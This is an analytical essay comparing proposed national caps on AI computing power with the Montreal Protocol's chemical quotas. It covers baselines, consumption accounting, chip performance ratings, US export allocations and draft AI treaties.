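# National Caps on AI Computing Power, Judged by How the Ozone Treaty's Quotas Were Enforced

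## The ozone treaty and the idea of a national cap on computing power

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is an international treaty that limits how much of certain industrial chemicals each country may make and use. The chemicals went mostly into refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams. Once they escape, most of them destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and that ozone shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, and its members have tightened it several times since. It has worked unusually well. When the members met in Kigali in November 2026, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the treaty, said countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

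Since 2023 several groups of researchers have proposed limits on the computing power used for artificial intelligence. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that set limits for individual countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the next administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. So nobody has yet run a national cap on computing power for long enough to learn from it. The ozone treaty's caps on chemicals provide nearly four decades of experience, including a fair amount about how companies get round them. Some of that experience should apply to chips and data centres, though not all of it will.

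### The Protocol's limits and schedules

A country that has joined the Protocol is a Party, and so is the European Union. For each group of controlled substances, the treaty sets a baseline from a Party's past level and limits the Party to a falling percentage of that baseline each year. The main limit is on consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. Countries that manufacture the chemicals also have a limit on production.

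The Protocol limited CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) first. Developed countries had to hold their consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, cut it to a quarter of that level in 1994 and end it in 1996, except for uses that the Parties jointly accept as essential. Manufacturers could move this fast partly because they already had HCFCs, related chemicals that do many of the same jobs and harm ozone much less. Because HCFCs still do some harm, the Parties gave them their own schedule and asked governments to confine them to uses where nothing better exists. Much of the industry then switched to HFCs, which do not deplete ozone but trap heat very strongly. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFCs under the Protocol. Countries measure them by their warming effect, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and must cut them to 15 or 20 per cent of the baseline rather than to zero.

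Developing countries work to later dates. A developing country qualified as an Article 5 party, after the article that sets out the terms, if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of CFCs and halons (chemicals for putting out fires). It could then delay the early rounds of cuts by ten years, and for HCFCs and HFCs it has a separate timetable. These are the main yearly limits on consumption, as percentages of each Party's own baseline:

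| Chemicals | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 100% from mid-1989, 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | Ten years' delay, zero from 2010 |
| HCFCs | 100% from 1996, 65% from 2004, 25% from 2010, 10% from 2015, zero from 2020 | 100% from 2013, 90% from 2015, 65% from 2020, 32.5% from 2025, zero from 2030 |
| HFCs | 90% from 2019, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 | 100% from 2024, 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040, 20% from 2045 |

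The schedules have exceptions. Both groups keep a small HCFC allowance for ten years after their zero date, mostly for servicing old equipment. A few developed countries began their HFC cuts a year later than the rest, and a second group of developing countries has no HFC limit until 2028.

The Protocol sets limits for Parties, not individual companies, and leaves each government to decide how to stay within its limit. It does require governments to license imports and exports, since 2000 for the older chemicals and since 2019 for HFCs, with some leeway for developing countries. Governments usually connect the national limit to the licences by giving companies quotas, also called allowances. For example, a developed country with an HFC baseline of 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent may consume 6 million tonnes in 2026, when its limit is 60 per cent of the baseline. The government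 divides the 6 million among its importers and manufacturers, often based on past sales. An importer then needs a licence to bring HFCs in, and officials subtract each shipment from its quota. Customs officers can turn away unlicensed cargo. Without licences, the government might learn that it had exceeded its limit only from its annual statistics, which the Protocol gives it nine months to compile.

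The treaty also gives countries reasons to join. Parties may not trade controlled substances with countries outside the treaty. Developed countries pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of complying. The Parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years.

The Parties can also change the limits without a new treaty. They try for consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. Six months later the change binds every Party, including those that voted against it.

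### Chips held, chips bought and calculations run

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Developers need many of them for training, which creates a model by adjusting it against huge quantities of data, and more for inference, which means running the finished model for its users. Nvidia's data-centre products are the best-known AI chips, and people who write about limits often count in units of one of them, the H100. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group which warns that AI far smarter than people could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

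Amounts of calculation are usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the total number of calculations in a training run, from FLOPS, the number a chip or a cluster of chips can do per second.

A national cap could limit the stock of chips a country holds, the flow of chips it makes or imports in a year, or use, meaning the computing done on chips already in place. For the worldwide stock, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to an owner. The ozone limits apply to flow, since they count a year's production and trade and ignore chemicals already in equipment.

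Suppose a treaty lets a country buy 100,000 AI chips a year, and a chip lasts five years. If the country buys its full quota every year, after five years it has half a million chips, the newer ones faster than the older. A stock cap of 300,000 would have stopped its purchases after the third year, or made owners scrap an old chip for each new one. A use cap would restrict what the chips do, for instance by forbidding training runs above a certain size, without limiting how many the country buys or holds. To check a cap on stock or flow, inspectors mainly need to find and count the chips, but to check a cap on use they need to know what the chips are doing, which is much harder.

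Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed in a low-precision format, take about a week to do 10^22 FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) and two years to do 10^24. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in a little over a day. A limit on how many chips someone may keep out of sight therefore determines how long a forbidden training run would take in secret, which is why the MIRI draft limits both hidden chips and the computation used in training.

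Some caps on use would not require removing any chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. The share that goes to making models more capable would then be capped. In their illustration, that share falls from 64 per cent to 19 per cent, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. They estimate that capping the share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development very rapidly. They think a year is probably too short, and would use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

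### The case for national caps

People want these caps for quite different reasons, and the reason matters for how a cap would work.

The researchers behind most of the treaty proposals fear a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe, that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that governments would not accept a risk that high from any other industry. They would rather limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computing power used for training. Al Ramiah and colleagues also choose to limit computing power, partly because a government can then step in before a dangerous model exists. Computing power is also practical to regulate. Christoph points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that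 companies already meter, log and bill it, much as a regulator can measure carbon at the smokestack. Few firms can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the advanced logic, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

The argument for capping computing power across countries is that a careful company or country loses out if it acts alone. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, writes that voluntary limits benefit whoever ignores them, and that the same goes for governments. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

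A country can also limit other countries' computing power for its own advantage. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers from the American rule of January 2025 that it was meant to keep the training of leading models in the United States and trusted partner countries, and to make other countries depend on American infrastructure before China could offer them an alternative. A country limited in this way has little reason to help enforce the cap, whereas the ozone treaty relies on each government to police its own companies.

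### The case against

One objection is that a limit on computing power does not limit AI very well. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that caps may be worth having, but notes that a cap on training would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over two years, and a developer could then train it legally under a fixed limit of 10^24. They propose restricting research into better algorithms as well, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. This seems to be the weakest part of the proposal, because a government can count chips, but it would have to monitor several thousand researchers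 to stop them from developing better algorithms.

Caps would also have serious drawbacks. Finke observes that broad limits give up the benefits of better AI, so most proposals plan for the limits to end. Finke adds that governments will hesitate to sign an agreement that leaves them no way out. Christoph, who favours a cap, warns that the monitoring could become a tool for state surveillance of private firms. Scher and colleagues concede the risk of abuse but reply that an uncontrolled race carries a greater one, since whoever builds a superintelligence first might hold more power than any government. That reply will probably persuade only readers who already think such a system is close.

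The political objections look harder to answer than the technical ones. In September 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump had rejected a slowdown because, he said, America must stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks a deal is possible, but not one that leaves China permanently second. He would have Washington threaten to throttle trade to get a deal.

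Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the United States and China may well fear the same disaster, but that this does not settle who keeps the lead, who inspects whom, or how to share the gains. Washington would reject terms that let Chinese firms catch up, and Beijing would see terms that preserved the American lead as containment. The ozone treaty faced a milder version of this problem and solved it with later deadlines and money for developing countries. Richer countries could accept this because it did not give a military rival an advantage. With AI, the country that most needs concessions is China, which the United States least wants to help.

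### Proposals so far

The idea of a national compute cap goes back at least to October 2023, when *Taking control* (2023) called on the United States and the United Kingdom to adopt national caps immediately and then lead efforts toward a treaty. Miotti (2023) soon published a draft treaty, written with Akash Wasil, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Countries would report their own large concentrations of chips and meet every year in Geneva to review the limits, which the drafters expected to fall as algorithms improved. The draft left enforcement mostly for later, committing countries to negotiate "in good faith" over an agency that would check compliance, and it did not define how many chips make a large concentration.

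The MIRI draft fills in much of what Miotti left open. It too bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but the two limits are not quite equivalent because Miotti counted 32-bit operations, while MIRI counts 16-bit operations or the raw total, whichever is higher. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone could train below 10^22 FLOP without approval. These limits are strict by the standards of the time, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models are freely available and nobody can recall them, so the draft lets people keep using existing models but limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

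To make the training limits checkable, the draft would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be housed, within 120 days, in a facility that its government had declared to the new authority. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but the owners of a small cluster might have to ship it to a bigger centre and use it over a network.

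An Executive Council, consisting at first of only the United States and China, would run the system by consensus, so those two countries would each have a veto and no others would. Under the Protocol, by contrast, a majority of developing countries can block a new cut. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips and coordinate inspections. In an emergency its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The draft's trade rules resemble the ozone treaty's. Members could trade chips with each other but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members.

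The MIRI draft contains only one flow limit, an optional one under which the Council could restrict the number of AI chips the world makes each year to enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a cap on chip production in only two, MIRI's and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, of whom Koopmanschap was one. Neither MIRI nor Miotti sets a limit for any particular country. Both apply the same ceiling to every training run wherever it takes place, so a country could hold ten times as many chips as its neighbour without breaking a rule. Anyone who wants a national cap in the Montreal sense, with one baseline and percentage for France and another for India, would have to write most of it from scratch.

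Christoph's proposal is closer to the ozone quotas. A regulator would cap the total computing power used for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers could trade. A developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. He bases this on the EU carbon market, and acknowledges that in its early years there were too many permits and prices collapsed.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, rather than forecasts, a deal between the United States and China. In its scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, concessions that Friedman doubts Washington would make.

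*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and as reliant on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters inside the chip and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. The proposals could also become unworkable. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime much like MIRI's that allows people to run existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers train a model that is, governments would have to find and monitor even the small clusters that can run it, which may be prohibitively difficult.

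### Where chips differ from chemicals

Refrigerant leaks, so the owner of an air conditioner has to buy more, and once the supply stops, use declines as the equipment wears out. Because this can take a while, the Protocol permits a little HCFC for servicing after the phase-out date. A chip, by contrast, needs only electricity to keep working. Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an AI chip at a few years, so a halt in purchases would eventually run down a country's stock, but until then a limit on purchases would leave existing chips in service. Their draft therefore provides for finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones, and it counts even a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

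The ozone chemicals also had substitutes, and the treaty pays developing countries to switch to them. A refrigerator maker could change to a gas that didn't damage the ozone layer and still sell refrigerators. AI chips have no comparable replacement in training the most capable models. The nearest thing is a more efficient algorithm, which, unlike the substitute gases, can defeat the purpose of the limit. Christoph writes that "Compute is not harm", and a developer that finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power can comply with the cap and still produce the model it was meant to prevent.

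The two systems can also tolerate different amounts of cheating. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total worldwide emissions, so each smuggled tonne adds only its own share, and a treaty that eliminates 99.5 per cent of the problem is a great success. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". By that standard, a cap that covered 99.5 per cent of the world's chips could still fail, because about 100,000 chips would remain outside it. People who want caps for milder reasons, such as slowing the AI race a little, could accept far more leakage.

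Finally, people can use computing power from abroad. Refrigerant has to be where the cooling happens, but a company in one country can train a model over a network on chips in another. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's includes limits on cloud access for countries outside the agreement. A national cap would have to settle which country's total includes the rented chips. If they count toward the country where they are located, a country at its limit can exceed it by renting chips abroad. If they count toward the customer's country, the cloud company has to find out who its customers are and where they are working.

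## How a country's use is counted

The Montreal Protocol calculates a country's use of ozone-depleting chemicals by adding imports to production and subtracting exports. Because it doesn't measure use directly, a mechanic who refills an air conditioner reports nothing, and the drafters never had to decide which country's total should include a rented machine. This method saves a great deal of paperwork, and it is an obvious model for counting AI chips, which also come from a few factories and are shipped across borders.

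### The Protocol's arithmetic

The calculation is in *Article 3*, as the Ozone Secretariat publishes it. For each chemical, the government multiplies the tonnes made in a year by a weight that reflects how much harm the chemical does, then adds up the results for all the chemicals in the same group. It does the same for imports and for exports, and then puts the totals into the treaty's definition:

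consumption = production + imports − exports

When governments calculate production, they subtract any amount that companies destroyed by a method the Parties have approved or used up as feedstock for other chemicals. Feedstock is the much larger deduction. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025), 17 Parties used about 2.15 million tonnes of controlled substances as feedstock in 2023, while 28 Parties destroyed about 16,000 tonnes. Recycled gas doesn't count as production either.

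Since 1993 a Party has not been able to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty when calculating its consumption, so those sales count toward its own limit. Gas inside a finished product doesn't count as trade. If a factory in Thailand fills an air conditioner and sells it to Kenya, the gas counts as Thailand's consumption, although Kenya will buy the gas to refill the machine when it leaks.

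For the older chemicals, the weight is the ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which compares the damage from a tonne of the chemical with the damage from a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has a weight of 1, while HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, has a weight of 0.055. The *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, puts the latest HCFC consumption of the 147 developing countries at 218,555 tonnes, or 12,857 ODP tonnes after weighting. For HFCs, the weight is the global warming potential, which compares the heat a tonne traps over a century with the heat trapped by a tonne of carbon dioxide.

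Suppose a country makes 1,050 tonnes of HFC-134a, a common gas in car air conditioning, destroys 50 tonnes of it and exports another 200. It also imports 500 tonnes of R-404A, a blend used in supermarket freezers. HFC-134a has a weight of 1,430. R-404A has a weight of 3,922, the average for its ingredients (44 per cent HFC-125, 52 per cent HFC-143a and 4 per cent HFC-134a).

| | Tonnes | Weight | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
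|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-134a made, after destruction | 1,000 | 1,430 | 1,430,000 |
| R-404A imported | 500 | 3,922 | 1,961,000 |
| HFC-134a exported | −200 | 1,430 | −286,000 |
| Consumption | 1,300 | | 3,105,000 |

Suppose that supermarkets replace some of their freezers, and the country imports 200 tonnes of R-404A and 300 tonnes of HFC-134a instead. It still consumes 1,300 tonnes of gas, but its total falls by 24 per cent, to 2,357,400. An importer with a fixed quota can bring in 2.7 tonnes of HFC-134a for every tonne of R-404A it gives up. Companies therefore have a reason to drop the most harmful gases first, without the government having to tell them which ones.

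The weights stay the same from year to year because they are part of the treaty. The figure of 1,430 for HFC-134a comes from a 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The panel has since revised it to 1,300 and then to 1,530, but the Parties still use the old number. That number is slightly inaccurate, but keeping it means that a country's baseline and its current total are in the same units.

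The formula also provides a crude check. Because one country's exports are another's imports, world consumption should equal world production, and any difference for a group of countries should be its net trade with everyone else. The Environmental Investigation Agency found that developing countries produced more HCFCs than they consumed in every year from 2014 to 2024, by a total of 19,976 ODP tonnes. Some of that could be legal sales to developed countries, which did not reach their zero limit until 2020. The rest might be careless reporting or something more serious, and nobody can tell which from the totals alone.

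### The annual report to the Ozone Secretariat

In most countries, a national ozone officer, usually in the environment ministry, compiles the figures from licences, customs records and company returns. Article 7 of the Protocol requires each country to send them to the Ozone Secretariat by 30 September, nine months after the end of the reporting year. The report lists production, imports and exports of each chemical, with separate entries for feedstock and for amounts destroyed.

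According to the Ozone Secretariat's guide to the Article 7 forms, the officer enters quantities in ordinary tonnes, and the software splits any blend into its ingredients. Before submitting, the officer can see the country's calculated consumption next to its limit. The officer may name the source country of each import or enter a single total. For 2023, only 88 of the 168 Parties that reported imports named any source countries. A government can revise its figures later.

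Every Party has reported for every year from 1986 to 2023, though not always on time. For 2017, 190 of 197 met the September deadline, but for 2023 only 163 of 198 did. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8* (2025) records that 170 reported their 2024 figures on time and that all but Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe had reported by the end of October. The Parties encourage one another to report by 30 June, which helps the Multilateral Fund spot countries in trouble, but the number that do so has fallen from 133 for 2017 to 74 for 2024.

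A complete set of reports can still contain errors. For 2023, 15 Parties left cells blank, and the Secretariat had to ask whether the blanks meant zero. Sri Lanka reported consuming 21.9 ODP tonnes of the pesticide methyl bromide, when its limit was zero. All of the gas had been used to fumigate cargo against pests, which the Protocol does not count, so Sri Lanka later corrected the recorded purpose and its reported consumption fell to zero.

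The EU can report its imports and exports as a single bloc, and it has one total for consumption. A cylinder shipped from Germany to Poland does not count as an export. This is sensible because the EU has no customs posts on its internal borders where the cylinder could be counted.

In July 2026 two groups of countries proposed improvements to licensing. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026) describes a draft from the African states, which want a checklist for a good licensing system and a study of free licensing software that customs offices could connect to their own systems. Canada, the EU and others had a similar draft on licensing and data reporting, partly to remind Parties of earlier decisions the Parties had forgotten.

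### Rating a chip

To add up different chips, a government needs something like the ODP. The US export rules use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the largest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could do in a second. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. An Nvidia H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion steps, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it does about twice as many operations a second, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is almost the same. If the formula left out bit length, a manufacturer could double or halve a chip's rating by choosing which speed to quote.

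A chip needs a licence under the strictest American controls if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance is high for its area. The area test stops manufacturers from avoiding the controls by selling several small chips in place of a big one.

Like the ODP, TPP converts different products into one unit, but it measures top speed rather than harm. It also ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 and therefore the same TPP, but it has more memory and can read it over 40 per cent faster, so it usually runs large models faster. A country with a limit in TPP would therefore buy H200s. An error in a gas's weight is usually modest and does not change, whereas chip designers can study a formula and design chips to exploit its gaps. American regulators have already had to add a limit on memory speed to one of their rules.

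### The US country allocations

Only the US government has written national limits in this unit. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy nearly freely, China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and every other country received 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s.

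India and Iceland had the same allocation. A government could get up to double that amount by giving Washington assurances about security. The Bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation, and refuse them afterwards.

However, a lot of chips did not count towards the country's total. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. A company that passed a security review could become a "validated end user" with an allocation of its own, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains. Several such companies could operate in one country. The news site Tom's Hardware gives the main limits in H100s in *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, and dividing by 15,824 gives the same numbers:

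| Who receives the chips | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Counts towards the country's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one buyer, each year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | No |
| A country, through ordinary licences, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | Yes |
| The same, with government assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | Yes |
| One validated company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | No |
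| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | No |

So a single validated company could have held more than six times as many chips as the rest of its country combined. In effect, the "national cap" limited only companies that the United States had not vetted, and gave them a strong incentive to get vetted. That fits the White House's aim in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

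The Bureau also seems not to have decided whether to count a stock or a flow. It described the allocation as a cumulative installed base and promised that chips which broke, moved or changed hands would no longer count. But it planned to measure each country's progress by adding up the TPP on the licences it approved in a calendar year. A licence records what a buyer may import, but not whether the chip still works two years later. Chips that had arrived before January 2025 did not count.

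The EU's open borders also caused trouble. Ten members were on the list of allies and the other 17 had allocations. A seller would have needed a licence to send servers from Germany to Poland, but no customs officer would have checked for it at the border. The Bureau also looked at who owned the buyer. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Volvo, which would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. The Protocol goes by a factory's location, whoever owns it.

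The allocation did not limit what a country could do with its chips, either. If a country had put all 50,000 H100s into one cluster and run them at half their top speed, it could have done 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. The Bureau required a licence to export a non-public model trained with that many operations. In practice many buyers would have shared the 50,000 chips, so this is an upper limit.

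### The withdrawal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. In April, the Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA (2025), told the Bureau that the rule was "poorly calibrated" and put country-by-country quotas on a vast range of mainstream products, whatever their use. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that countries in the middle group would turn to open-source AI, where China leads, and that the caps would hit Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data centre industry.

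Under the new administration, the Bureau announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the Framework. It argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and that treating dozens of countries as second-tier would have damaged relations with them. Neither reason has much to do with counting, and the Bureau's tally was never really tested.

The AI Diffusion Rule is defunct in practice but seems not to have been formally repealed. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. In July 2026 the Federal Register's entry for the rule still had no note of a repeal, only an agenda item in which the Bureau had renamed its project "Rescinding: Framework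 for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". A copy of the export regulations that CustomsMobile checked in late August 2026 still included instructions for applicants if a country had a TPP allocation. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct. According to Tom's Hardware, the Commerce Department has denied that it plans to bring the rule back, though it is working on new controls.

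### Half of American sales

In January 2026 the Bureau introduced a different kind of volume limit for China. Until then, its default was to refuse licenses for exporting advanced AI chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, both qualify for this review.

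The exporter must show that the total TPP of the chip model sent to China and Macau will be no more than half the total TPP of the same model that American customers have received for use in the United States. The count runs from the model's launch to the date of the application. If Americans had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. That would be 7.9 billion TPP, or ten times what the Framework would have allowed India in three years through ordinary licences. The exporter must also meet several other conditions, including showing that the sales will not delay any American order, and officials can still refuse the application. The Bureau expected only about 100 extra applications a year.

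The Protocol calculates a country's limit from its own past consumption, while the U.S. limit on chip sales to China depends on how much American companies buy. Each chip model has its own ceiling, which rises when American companies buy more of that model and stops rising once they move on to a newer one. Sales of the MI325X therefore do not use up room for the H200. When chips wear out, the Bureau does not subtract them from the count. The limit does not cap China's total computing power, because it covers only one source of supply and leaves out the chips that Chinese companies make.

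The exporter supplies both figures in the ratio. The Bureau promises to check them routinely, and an independent American laboratory must test chips from each shipment to confirm what they can do, but it doesn't verify how many there are. Counting should still be easier here than it was for the Framework, because very few companies sell these chips and they know their own sales.

### A national compute balance

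Neither American rule adds up what a whole country has. Someone who wanted a true national total could adapt the Protocol's formula like this:

change in a year = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips retired

Suppose a country's factories make 20,000 chips with a TPP of 5,000 each. The country imports 60,000 H100s and exports 10,000 of them, and its data centres scrap 30,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, which have a TPP of 4,992.

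| | Chips | TPP each | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 20,000 | 5,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Imported | 60,000 | 15,824 | 949,440,000 |
| Exported | −10,000 | 15,824 | −158,240,000 |
| Retired | −30,000 | 4,992 | −149,760,000 |
| Change | 40,000 | | 741,440,000 |

The country has gained 40,000 chips, but its computing power has risen by the equivalent of almost 47,000 H100s because it scrapped slow chips and bought fast ones. The balance has to include chips that arrive inside finished servers, as the American controls do. Data centres generally buy servers rather than loose chips, so following the Protocol's rule for air conditioners would leave out most imported chips.

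The biggest gap is the chips the country already had. If it began the year with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, the purchases in the table added about 16 per cent, and a balance that started from zero would miss most of the country's computing power. Most existing chips would be counted when their owners declared them, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume, and outsiders could check those declarations only roughly. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced chips, of which 1.12 million belong to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even a known owner may keep its chips in any country, and Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15 per cent of the total.

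Counting retired chips is nearly as awkward. A government is unlikely to inspect every dead chip, so it would probably assume a rate. If 5 per cent of the 300,000 H100s wear out each year, about 257,000 are left after three years. If the government assumes 20 per cent, it will count only 154,000 and let its companies import another 103,000 to replace chips that still work. A country near its limit would want to assume a high rate. Under the Protocol, countries have a similar incentive to overstate how much of a chemical they have destroyed, which is why destruction only counts if the company used an approved method. A chip balance would need a similar rule.

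Even if a country's chips are counted perfectly, the count becomes a less accurate measure of what they can do as software improves. A tonne of HFC-134a will warm the planet as much in 2036 as it did in 2019. But at the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a country whose total stays at 300,000 H100s can do next year what would have taken 900,000 this year. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year, much faster than under any of the Protocol's schedules. The Bureau instead planned to raise its limits for validated companies eightfold between the start of 2025 and 2027, to keep those companies about a year behind the size of cluster that the best models would need.

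Finally, the balance leaves out renting. If the country's companies rent 60,000 H100s abroad while foreigners rent 20,000 of the ones at home, its residents are using 340,000, not 300,000. Officials could add a line for net rentals, but they would have to take the figure from cloud companies' records because rentals don't pass through customs.

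## Baselines, exemptions and stockpiles

A country can report every tonne correctly and stay under its limit every year while its companies carry on much as before. The baseline may be so high that the limit never restricts them, most of what the factories make may be exempt, or importers may have built up large stocks before the limit began. Nearly all of this is legal, and some of it is sensible, but it is much easier to prevent while drafting a cap than to fix later.

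### Choosing the baseline years

For developed countries, the Parties set each main baseline from years that were already over. For developing countries they chose years still to come. The Ozone Secretariat lists them in the key to its data tables:

| Chemicals | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1986 | Average of 1995 to 1997 |
| HCFCs | 1989, plus 2.8% of that year's CFC consumption | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
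| HFCs | Average of 2011 to 2013, plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | Average of 2020 to 2022, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline |

In calculating their HFC baselines, five former Soviet states add 25 per cent of their HCFC baseline instead of 15 per cent. A second group of developing countries, which includes India, uses 2024 to 2026 as its baseline years for HFCs.

There were decent reasons for the difference. Use was growing quickly in developing countries, so a past baseline would have held them to a level they had already outgrown. But a company that learned in 2016 that its quota might depend on its sales in 2020 had more than three years to prepare.

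*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I*, the 2007 decision that sped up the HCFC phase-out, set 2009 and 2010 as the baseline years for developing countries. That same year the Environmental Investigation Agency warned the Parties of signs of rapid growth in HCFC production. To keep production from growing out of control, EIA (2007) asked them to use 2007 as the baseline instead and to freeze production from 2008.

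Production did keep growing. Pick-upau, a Brazilian environmental group, quotes Zhang Lijun, a Chinese vice environment minister, as saying that China made over 70 per cent of the world's HCFCs and that its HCFCs had grown by 11 per cent a year over the previous three years. At that rate, a baseline from 2009 and 2010 would be about 30 per cent higher than one from 2007. The remark is reposted, and it is unclear exactly what Zhang was counting.

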